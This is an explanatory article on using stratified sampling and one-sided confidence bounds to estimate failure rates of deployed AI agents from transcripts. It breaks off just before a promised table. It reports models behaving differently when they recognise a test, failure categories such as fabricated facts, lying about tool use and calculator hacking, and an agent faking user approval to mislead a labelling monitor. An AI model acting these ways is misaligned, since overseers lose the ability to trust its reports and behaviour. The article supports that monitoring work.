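# Stratified sampling and confidence bounds for checking deployed AI behaviour when some groups contain few transcripts

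## What can a sample of live transcripts show about a deployed AI system?

Companies that run AI systems store transcripts of how people and programs use them. Developers and outside auditors read some of these transcripts to find out how often a system misbehaves. Each transcript contains the messages from one session, the system's tool calls (such as a web search, a file edit or a command on a server) and their results. A large product generates far more transcripts than anyone can read, so reviewers draw a sample and infer from it how the system behaved in the rest. They often use a judge, which is a language model that labels each transcript as a failure or not.

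Two techniques from survey statistics help reviewers estimate failure rates from a sample of transcripts. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the traffic into groups and draw from each group separately. They then use each group's sample to calculate a confidence bound, which is how high the true failure rate in that group could plausibly be. This is hardest for groups with few transcripts, such as those from AI agents working unattended on sensitive systems, where a single failure can do serious damage.

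Suppose a reviewer reads 40 randomly drawn transcripts of such an agent and finds no failures. The point estimate of the failure rate, which is failures divided by transcripts, is 0%. But 40 clean transcripts are quite likely even if the agent sometimes fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 40 clean transcripts is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is 67% at a true rate of 1%, 30% at 3% and 13% at 5%. The chance drops to 5% at a true rate of about 7.2%. Statisticians call 7.2% the upper bound at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples.

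Suppose the developer had decided in advance that a failure rate above 1% is unacceptable. The 40 transcripts cannot show whether the agent meets that threshold. An agent that fails three times as often as the threshold allows would still produce no failures in a sample of this size almost one time in three. The upper bound of 7.2% is not evidence that the agent exceeds the threshold either, since a rate of 0.01% fits the sample even better than a rate of 5% does. Surgeons face the same problem with a new technique that has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, recommends looking at the interval between zero and an upper limit before calling the technique safe.

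### The basic terms

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant that handled 10,000 sessions last week. Those sessions are the *population*, everything the reviewer wants to draw conclusions about. The company has since deleted 1,000 of them at the users' request, which leaves a *sampling frame* of 9,000, the transcripts that someone can actually draw. Any result applies to those 9,000, and extending it to the deleted 1,000 requires assuming that they were similar.

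The *sampling unit* is the item the reviewer draws and judges, which can be a session, an account, a tool call, or a turn (one reply by the system). The *failure rate* is the share of those units that show a defined unwanted behaviour, so it depends on the unit. If the 9,000 sessions contain 90,000 turns, and 270 sessions contain one bad turn each, the failure rate is 3% of sessions but 0.3% of turns.

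In a *probability sample*, every unit in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A random draw of 300 sessions from the 9,000 gives each session a 1 in 30 chance. Reading the 300 sessions that users complained about may well turn up more failures, but no formula can convert that count into a failure rate for all 9,000.

A *stratum* is one of the non-overlapping groups the reviewer divides the traffic into before sampling. Suppose a person watched the assistant in 8,100 sessions and nobody did in the other 900. A random draw of 300 would include only about 30 unattended sessions, so the reviewer draws 150 from each stratum instead. The reviewer then gives each sampled session a *weight*, the number of sessions it represents, which is 8,100 / 150 = 54 in the watched stratum and 900 / 150 = 6 in the unattended one. If the reviewer finds 3 failures among the watched sessions and 15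 among the unattended, the unweighted failure rate is 18 / 300 = 6%, which is far too high an estimate for the traffic as a whole. The weighted estimate is 3 × 54 + 15 × 6 = 252 failures in 9,000 sessions, or 2.8%.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For the 15 failures in 150 unattended sessions, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to about 16%. A *one-sided bound* is a single end of such a range, with all the permitted error on that side. Someone who only wants to know whether a rate is too high needs only the upper bound.

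The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval matters when the sample contains no failures. With 40 clean transcripts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 7.2%, but the upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is 8.8%. The two-sided method reserves half of its 5% error for the chance that the lower end is too high, which cannot happen at zero failures because the lower end is zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval software labels 95% in this situation therefore gives 97.5% confidence.

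*Coverage* is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If 1,000 reviewers each sampled the same traffic and 950 of their intervals contained the true rate, coverage would be 95%. If only 880 did, coverage would be 88%, even if the method was labelled as 95%. Decision Science News plotted upper bounds for true rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, and explains that about 95% of the bounds should lie above the true rate and 5% below it. Coverage describes the method over many samples, so a reviewer with one sample cannot tell whether their interval is among the 5% that miss the true rate.

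### Live transcripts and prepared tests

Developers also check a model with prepared tests, which are fixed sets of tasks chosen to provoke failures they already know about. In a December 2026 account of how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), OpenAI describes such tests as one of three approaches. The second is observing the model in training and in real use. In the third, OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search adversarially for ways to make the model misbehave.

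Prepared tests are good for comparing one model with the next and for noticing when an old problem returns, but they are poor evidence of how often anything happens. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.2 system card, the safety document released with that model, that it built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. The results of adversarial audits depend on the auditors' access and resources, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out, and they also do not show how frequent a problem is in real use. Only a probability sample of the traffic itself can measure that frequency.

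Real use also produces situations that nobody thought to test. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model trained for very long tasks, which it had released to a limited group of its staff. Their use revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions. OpenAI concluded that a test is most useful when it matches the mix and length of real sessions.

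A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a prepared test of whether an agent respects warnings and in similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

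The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. When it guessed correctly, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite behaviour, it succeeded in 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, a developer who had treated the test score as a real-world failure rate would have overestimated failures by a wide margin, an error few people worry about. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the test was still of some use for ranking them.

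In its December account, OpenAI acknowledges several limits of live transcripts. Rare failures may appear only after prolonged observation. OpenAI's monitors can miss misbehaviour, and when safeguards block an action, the transcripts don't show what the model would have done without them. Users, tasks and settings change, so a difference between two months may have little to do with the model. (In the study described next, rates also changed from week to week under the same model.) Internal use reflects the work of OpenAI's researchers, which may not resemble other users' work.

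A larger sample helps with rare failures, but not with failures the judge cannot recognise. If the judge misses half of all cases of deception, a sample ten times the size gives a more precise estimate, but the estimate is still centred on half the true rate.

### The deployment simulation study

The main published case in which a developer compared forecast failure rates with rates measured in live traffic comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave. They draw user turns uniformly at random from recent traffic, remove everything after each sampled turn and have the new model write the next reply. A judge labels each reply, and the share of replies with a given label serves as the forecast. After release, they run the same judge on the new model's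 real traffic and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The data came only from users who allow such use, and several kinds of traffic are missing. GPT-5 Thinking judged the conversations, using a fixed prompt for each of 20 failure categories. Eleven categories, such as harassment and extremism, cover harmful content and unsafe responses in sensitive conversations. The other nine cover misalignment and awareness of being tested. They include fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, and calculator hacking, where it uses the browser tool as a calculator and acts as though it had searched.

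For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules before any of its members looked at the production results. However, it improved its method after the launch and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, one day before it opened the results, so these were not strictly pre-release forecasts.

One test compared how well the replay and Challenging Prompts predicted whether each failure would become more or less common. Challenging Prompts is OpenAI's existing test set of real prompts that had provoked bad replies in the past. In the 13 cases where a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the replay's accuracy is wide, from about 64% to nearly 100% if the cases are treated as independent draws. Over all 27 comparable cases, including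 those where little changed, the replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of rates that were off by a median factor of 1.5. A typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the production rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the live one.

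The team's main hypothesis failed. They had predicted that replay would beat a simple forecast that every failure stays as common as it was under the previous model. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.6567, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay beat the simple forecast in 8. The results favoured a second hypothesis, that replay would give more accurate rates than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error after seeing the results and does not count this as confirmation. The main result is somewhat encouraging for anyone who already samples live traffic, because last month's measured rate is hard to beat as a forecast unless behaviour changes a good deal.

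The study also examined evaluation awareness by asking GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests. The model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the prepared tests. Real context evidently removes most of the signs that a conversation is a test, at least in chat. OpenAI warns that for agents, inconsistent results from simulated tools can still reveal a replay.

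### Low rates and small strata

The production rates in the study are low. The table shows five rates that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, and what a random sample of 300 turns would contain if the sampled group had the same rate. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Failure category | Rate per 100,000 turns | Average failures in 300 turns | Chance that 300 turns contain none |
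|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 0.97 | 38% |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 0.62 | 54% |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 0.11 | 90% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.01 | 99% |

At 35 failures per 100,000, a sample of 300 contains 0.1 failures on average, so about 90% of such samples would contain none. If the rate were ten times lower, 99% would contain none. A sample of 300 with no failures therefore gives almost no evidence about which rate is the true one, and a sample that size can't show whether a new model has made the problem twice as common in a small stratum. It can still support an upper bound on the rate. OpenAI does not expect even the study's method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

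These rates are a poor guide to agents for two reasons. First, they count turns, and an agent may take hundreds of steps in a session. If each turn failed independently at 35 per 100,000, about 3.5% of sessions with 100 turns would contain a failure, well above a threshold of 1% per session. (Real failures probably cluster, which would lower the figure.) Second, they are averages over a broad mix of chat traffic, and a high failure rate in a small stratum may barely change the average. If a group makes up 1% of sessions and fails in 1% of them, and no other sessions fail, the overall rate is only 10 per 100,000. A uniform sample of 3,000 sessions would include about 30 from that group, and there is roughly a three in four chance that none of those 30 would contain a failure.

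Williams and colleagues drew their sample uniformly, but they suggest that future versions instead sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the resulting bias. The weights make this correction. To sample this way, someone has to decide, before reading any transcripts, where failures are likely or would do the most harm.

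## How should transcripts be grouped into strata by autonomy, context and size?

A reviewer who sorts transcripts into strata before reading them has to use facts already in the logs, such as which tools the agent could use, whether a person approved its actions and how long the session ran. Grouping by whether the agent disobeyed its user would separate good sessions from bad ones much better, but finding that out requires the review that sampling is meant to limit.

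Good strata meet three conditions. The reviewer can place every unit in exactly one stratum before sampling. The definitions stay the same over time, so that June's failure rate for unattended sessions can be compared with July's. The strata also differ in how often the system fails or how much harm a failure does. Day of the week meets the first two conditions but probably has little to do with failures, so stratifying by it would divide the review budget among seven groups with little benefit.

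If no transcripts are sampled from a group, the sample cannot show what that group contains. In *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined 2,000 sentences that other researchers had used to test a word list for detecting grievance, a warning sign in threat assessment. Half the sentences scored at least 0.30 on the word list. The other half were labelled "random", but all scored below 0.05, so the pool had no sentences scoring between those two values. Annotators found grievance or a related theme in 457 of the 1,000 high-scoring sentences and 228 of the 1,000 low-scoring ones.

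The pooled rate of 34% applies only to that half-and-half mix. If 5% of real sentences scored high and the rest scored low, the rate would be 24%. Even this correction doesn't cover sentences that score between 0.05 and 0.30, because the pool contains none. Tian and Rizoiu fixed the population for their own test set before scoring anything. They make claims about the whole population only from a uniform random draw, or from a stratified sample reweighted to a stated population.

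### Choosing the sampling unit first

The size of a stratum depends on whether the reviewer counts sessions or turns. Suppose a product has 900 sessions of 2 turns and 100 sessions of 50 turns. The long sessions make up 10% of sessions but contain 5,000 of the 6,800 turns, or 74%. A reviewer will therefore read mostly short sessions if they sample sessions at random, and mostly parts of long sessions if they sample turns.

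Either sample is fine as long as the failure rate is reported in the same unit. Suppose 1% of the short sessions and 10% of the long ones contain a failure. Then 9 + 10 = 19 of the 1,000 sessions contain a failure, or 1.9%. If the reviewer instead draws turns at random and judges the whole session around each one, long sessions are drawn 74% of the time and the expected failure rate is 7.6%. The reviewer can correct this by weighting each sampled session by 1 divided by its number of turns, since a 50-turn session is 25 times as likely to be drawn as a 2-turn one.

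Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A few very long agent sessions can therefore supply a large part of any sample of tool calls.

The session is usually the best unit for agents, because a failure can develop over several steps. An agent might read a password in one step and use it without permission twenty steps later, and neither tool call would look wrong alone. Tool calls are a better unit for narrower questions, such as how often an agent runs an irreversible command, and accounts are better for measuring how many customers have been affected at least once.

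A sample of sessions can also be used for measurements on individual turns. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) describes a test set of 200 sessions drawn from about four weeks of a game's production logs. Sessions were the sampling unit, but two of the measures count the roughly 1,000 turns within them. The set was small enough for two people to label every session in full.

### How Anthropic measured autonomy

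Autonomy is an obvious variable for strata, because an agent working alone has nobody to catch its mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured it in Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish, and in the public API, through which customers' own software calls the Claude models.

In Claude Code, much of the evidence came directly from the logs. The default settings require the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

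More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them were watching the work and stepping in when needed. A stratum of auto-approved sessions therefore shouldn't be treated as unsupervised.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

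The API study randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, using the surrounding context. The study then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions, but warns against reading much into any single value.

Anthropic could not measure API sessions because each request arrives separately and it cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of agent work. It also acknowledges that sampling tool calls over-represents work with many steps. An auditor with the same data could estimate a failure rate per tool call but not per session. Customers could make a per-session estimate possible by attaching a session number to each request.

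About 73% of the sampled calls appeared to involve a person in some way, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when there was none. The published data also omit clusters with too few calls or customers. This protects privacy but removes the kind of small groups an auditor may most want to see.

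### Scales of autonomy

A simple scale needs only two facts from the logs: whether the agent had to ask before acting, and whether a person was there. It has three levels:

- *Approved*: a person confirms each action that changes something.
- *Auto-approved*: the agent acts without asking while a person is present.
- *Unattended*: the agent acts without asking and nobody is present.

Product settings supply much of this information. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing with three settings, called assist, approve and autopilot. Under approve, the default, the agent may work freely inside the user's project but must ask before it writes elsewhere or submits a workflow to run. Reading logs and documents never needs approval. A session under approve can therefore contain many changes that nobody confirmed, so the reviewer has to define which actions count when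 grouping sessions by autonomy.

Reviewers also need a rule for deciding whether the user was present. The system in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts an autonomous session once the user has been away for more than 30 minutes, and a message in the record marks the start. Another cut-off might work just as well, as long as the reviewer keeps it the same from month to month.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings suggest if people approve everything without reading it. The paper proposes checking how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject what the agent proposes. A reviewer could put sessions with near-instant approvals in their own stratum, or at least tag them.

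Published schemes divide autonomy more finely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The risk-rating method in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels. The right-hand column below suggests what each level might look like in a log, and is not part of the scheme.

| Level | The user's role | Possible signs in a log |
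|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs all the agent's actions | Each action follows a specific request |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | The user edits work between the agent's steps |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The user answers questions from the agent |
| 4. Approver | Approves actions in specified risky situations | A few confirmations in a long run of actions |
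| 5. Observer | Can only monitor | No confirmations or answers |

Levels 2 and 3 would be hard to separate without reading the conversation, and level 5 does not distinguish a user who is watching from one who has left. The names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scheme with one by Morris and colleagues, in which level 2 is "consultant" and level 3 is "collaborator". Feng and colleagues use the opposite order because they name the user's role, while Morris and colleagues name the AI's.

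Some schemes change an agent's autonomy level over time. Under *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent must meet set targets to move up from suggesting code towards unattended delivery, and it drops back automatically if its results get worse. The reviewer then needs the level that applied during each session, which may differ from today's. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) codes autonomy by the authority the agent exercised in an incident, regardless of the product's advertised maximum. It rates an incident with the coding service Replit as semi-autonomous because the agent ran several consequential commands without separate approval, but within a task a user had given it.

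Other scales rate kinds of work and are hard to use for sorting sessions. The research organisation Epoch AI lists over sixty AI research tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic applied this scale to its own research. At level 4 the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

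The share of Anthropic's research work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If autonomy grows that fast in a product, reviewers can keep the same stratum definitions but need to recount the transcripts in each stratum for every sampling period. February's counts would give the wrong weights in August.

For most audits, the three-level scale is the best starting point because reviewers can apply it to every session with little effort and check it against logged events. Scores from a model can fill gaps where the logs don't show whether a person was present, but the model has to score every session in the frame, or a large random subset from which the reviewer draws the smaller sample.

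### Context: what a failure could damage

Autonomy alone is a weak indicator of harm. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs continuously without supervision but can use only a calculator. In Anthropic's API data, routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Strata based only on autonomy would treat the system checks as a greater concern than the retrieval of medical records.

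The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator IMDA, separates factors that make a failure more harmful from factors that make one more likely. Harm depends on how much error the field of use tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its changes can be reversed. Likelihood depends on autonomy and task complexity. Access to outside systems also affects likelihood, because an agent that reads untrusted web pages may pick up malicious instructions from them.

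Tools and permissions are the most convenient of these factors for strata because they are known before a session begins, including whether the agent can write to a customer database. Reversibility takes some judgement, but a team can go through the list of tools once and mark those with effects it cannot undo, such as a tool that emails customers. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a random draw of 1,000 tool calls would contain about eight.

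The subject of a session is harder to establish, and usually a model has to read the transcript. For its June study, Anthropic had a model assign each session to one of nine kinds of work, such as fixing code, operating software or analysing data. The company checked these labels against automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the broad label, but is weaker evidence that the model can tell fixing code from building something new.

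The mix of work also changed quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying it and running live systems, grew from 14% to 21%. If the strata are defined the same way over time, a reviewer can see whether a rise in the failure rate comes from such a shift or from the agent getting worse at the same work.

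A company can combine several factors into one grade. IMDA describes how one firm, Dayos, scored each type of IT support ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

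Dayos's tiers would make sensible strata, but they tie context to autonomy. The agent works without an engineer only on low-risk tickets, so some combinations of the two variables are empty. Comparing failure rates between tiers also couldn't show whether supervision reduces failures, because the supervised tickets are harder.

### Size: turns, tool calls, tokens and time

A longer session gives an agent more chances to fail. Size can be measured in turns, tool calls, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or running time. For a coding agent, tool calls are probably the best measure, because one turn may contain a single action or a hundred.

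The logs may not record the tool calls needed to group transcripts this way. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares six formats for recording agent traffic. Five record token counts and timings, but only two explicitly record tool calls. These formats are for testing the performance of the computers that run the models, so a product's own logs may well record more, but a reviewer should check before building strata on tool calls.

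Token counts and running time also have weaknesses. An agent that opens one large file may use more tokens than one that makes fifty small changes. Running time includes waiting for slow servers, and it falls when the developer speeds up the model. If the strata divide at 10 minutes, a faster model moves some sessions from the long stratum to the short one even though the work is the same.

A session's size is known only when it ends, so size can be used to sample stored transcripts but not to decide in real time which sessions to keep. A failure can also make a session longer, for instance when an agent keeps repeating a command that doesn't work. Size can therefore help find failures, but a higher failure rate in long sessions doesn't show that longer tasks cause failures.

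### Merging cells before the results are known

Each new variable multiplies the number of strata. Four levels of autonomy, five contexts and three sizes make 60 strata. If reviewers can read 3,000 transcripts, an equal split gives each stratum 50. Even with no failures in those 50, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, so no stratum could meet a 1% threshold (the next section gives the sample sizes that would be enough).

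Reviewers therefore merge cells, and they need to do it before they see the results. Suppose one cell shows 2 failures in 50 transcripts, or 4%. Someone who wanted a lower rate could merge it with five cells of equal size that had no failures and report 2 in 300, or 0.7%. Picking out the worst cells afterwards is the opposite mistake. If every one of the 60 cells had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about five of them would still show at least 2 failures in 50 by chance.

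A few rules settle most cases:

- Merge two cells only if a failure would do about as much harm in one as in the other.
- Join neighbouring levels, such as medium and long sessions, before distant ones.
- Give up the variable with the weakest known link to failure or harm first. This will often be size.
- Decide which cells are too small from the number of sessions in them. Earlier months' failures may guide the choice, but this month's may not.
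- Keep a small cell separate if a failure there would be serious, and read a larger share of it, or all of it.

The reviewer should record and date the merged groups before reading begins. The finer labels can stay attached to each transcript. *State-Grounded Conditioning* had tags for four kinds of problem, including slow responses and loss of coherence. It did not use them for sampling, but they were available later for diagnosis.

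Merging cells into one stratum can hide a high failure rate in one of them. Suppose a stratum of 10,000 sessions contains a cell of 500 in which the agent fails 10% of the time, and it never fails in the rest. The stratum's failure rate is 0.5%, which passes a threshold of 1%, although the cell would fail the same threshold if it were checked separately.

### An invented population of one million sessions

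Suppose an agent product handles 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and the session is the sampling unit. Its developer tolerates a failure rate of at most 1% in every stratum and can review 3,000 transcripts. The developer started with the 60 cells above, then reduced autonomy to the three levels its logs record, reduced context to two classes and stopped stratifying by size.

A session counts as *sensitive* if the agent had permission to change live systems, move money or read confidential data, whether or not it did so. All other sessions are *routine*. If the level of autonomy changed during a session, the session goes into the least supervised level it reached. These rules use only settings and logged events, so the developer can apply them to every session without reading the transcripts.

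| Stratum (invented example) | Sessions | Share of all sessions | Failing sessions at a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-routine | 700,000 | 70.0% | 7,000 |
| Approved-sensitive | 60,000 | 6.0% | 600 |
| Auto-approved-routine | 180,000 | 18.0% | 1,800 |
| Auto-approved-sensitive | 20,000 | 2.0% | 200 |
| Unattended-routine | 38,000 | 3.8% | 380 |
| Unattended-sensitive | 2,000 | 0.2% | 20 |
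| Total | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

With a single 1% failure threshold for all traffic, the agent could fail in all 2,000 unattended-sensitive sessions and still pass, because its overall failure rate would be 0.2%.

### When a session is in the wrong stratum

Strata based on logged settings contain few errors if the logging works, but those based on a model's labels will contain more. In another invented example, a product has 100,000 sessions, of which 2,000 are unattended. The model misses 20% of the unattended sessions and wrongly labels 1% of the other 98,000 as unattended. The stratum labelled unattended then holds 1,600 sessions that really were unattended and 980 that weren't, so 38% of it doesn't belong there. If the agent fails in 3% of unattended sessions and 0.2% of the rest, the failure rate in this mixed stratum is 1.9%.

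The estimate for all 100,000 sessions stays unbiased, because the reviewer still knows each session's chance of selection. But the mislabelling makes the stratum's results misleading and the estimate somewhat less precise. The 400 unattended sessions that the model missed contain about 12 failures, which are now among the 97,420 sessions labelled as attended. A sample of 500 from that stratum has only about a 6% chance of including one of the 12. If it does, that failure has a weight of 195 and raises the estimate sharply.

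Reviewers will notice some of these errors as they read. They may correct the label, but the session must keep the weight of the stratum it was drawn from. Suppose the reviewer also drew 500 sessions from the stratum labelled unattended, where each has a weight of about 5. If the reviewer relabelled an attended session as unattended and gave it the unattended weight, it would count as about 5 sessions when it represents 195.

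In Anthropic's manual checks, the labelling model rarely marked an action as unattended by mistake, but it missed some that were. A stratum built from such labels would contain few sessions that don't belong but would leave out some that do, and those would end up in groups that the reviewer samples lightly. An agent that falsely writes "the user has approved this" could also mislead the labelling model and put some of the most serious failures in the wrong stratum. An approval event recorded by the product itself is harder to fake than a statement in the transcript.

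Imperfect strata can still reduce the labelling needed. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) studies how to check deployed classifiers, models that sort items into categories, when errors are very rare and people can label only a few items. The method divides items into strata and, within each stratum, gives the items predicted to be most informative a higher chance of being drawn. It can give more precise estimates than stratification or importance sampling alone, even when the strata are poor and the predictions noisy, although very bad predictions reduce the benefit. These results concern the precision of the estimate, and a stratum with the wrong members would still have a misleading name.

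### Regrouping after sampling

A reviewer who drew a simple random sample before deciding on groups, or who can tell a session's group only by reading it, can use *post-stratification*. This means sorting the sampled sessions into groups afterwards and weighting each group to its known size in the population. The population counts must come from another source, such as billing records that show how many sessions each type of customer had.

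The coding assistant from the previous section has 900 unattended sessions in a frame of 9,000. A simple random sample of 300 might contain only 20 of them instead of the expected 30. If the reviewer finds 2 failures in those 20 and 1 in the 280 watched sessions, the unadjusted failure rate is 3 / 300 = 1.0%. Post-stratification weights each unattended session by 900 / 20 = 45 and each watched session by 8,100 / 280 ≈ 28.9, which raises the estimate to about 119 failures in 9,000 sessions, or 1.3%.

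This corrects the balance between the groups but adds no transcripts to either. The reviewer still has only 20 unattended sessions to judge from, whereas stratifying beforehand could have guaranteed 150. The reviewer also needs to define the groups before anyone counts failures, for the same reason as with merging.

In the hypothetical product with a million sessions, a simple random sample of 3,000 would contain six unattended-sensitive sessions on average. Even if all six were clean, the upper bound on that stratum's failure rate would be 39%, and reweighting could not lower it.

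## How many transcripts does each stratum need?

A reviewer needs enough transcripts from a stratum that a system failing at the threshold rate would very probably produce at least one failure among them. If there are none, the reviewer can conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 7.2% for 40 clean transcripts also works in reverse. The reviewer sets *p* to the threshold and the chance of *n* clean transcripts to 5%, then solves for *n*:

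(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a threshold of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the reviewer needs 299 clean transcripts. For a threshold of 0.1%, the number is 2,995.

### The rule of three

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the equation becomes *n* × *p* ≈ 2.996. After *n* transcripts without a failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A sample is large enough when it would contain three failures on average if the failure rate were at the threshold.

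The shortcut, 3/*n*, always gives a higher bound than the exact formula. For 40 clean transcripts it gives 7.5% instead of 7.2%, and for 10 it gives 30% instead of 26%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7). Its error is at most about 1% of the bound when *n* is at least 3. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%, and a 1% threshold then requires 230 or 459 clean transcripts, respectively.

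The rule became known through medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presented it to surgeons as "Hanley's simple formula", for use with more than 30 patients.

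Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167 = 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's rate, so the new agent could still be much worse. Even if both agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Showing that the new agent is safer would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

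An upper bound is useful for comparing with a threshold, but it is a poor estimate to use in other calculations. Winkler and colleagues describe how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 0.023%. Using that figure as the actual rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while an estimate that also drew on experts' knowledge of the test gives 5.3%. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm. If they use the upper bound as the false-alarm rate, they will mistake too many real alarms for false ones.

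### Samples that contain failures

If the reviewer finds one failure, the stratum's failure rate may still be below the threshold, but showing this takes a larger sample. The chance of at most one failure in *n* transcripts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, where the first term is the chance of none and the second is the chance of exactly one. With *p* = 1%, the sum first falls below 0.05 at 473 transcripts. The table shows the smallest samples that put the one-sided 95% upper bound below three thresholds.

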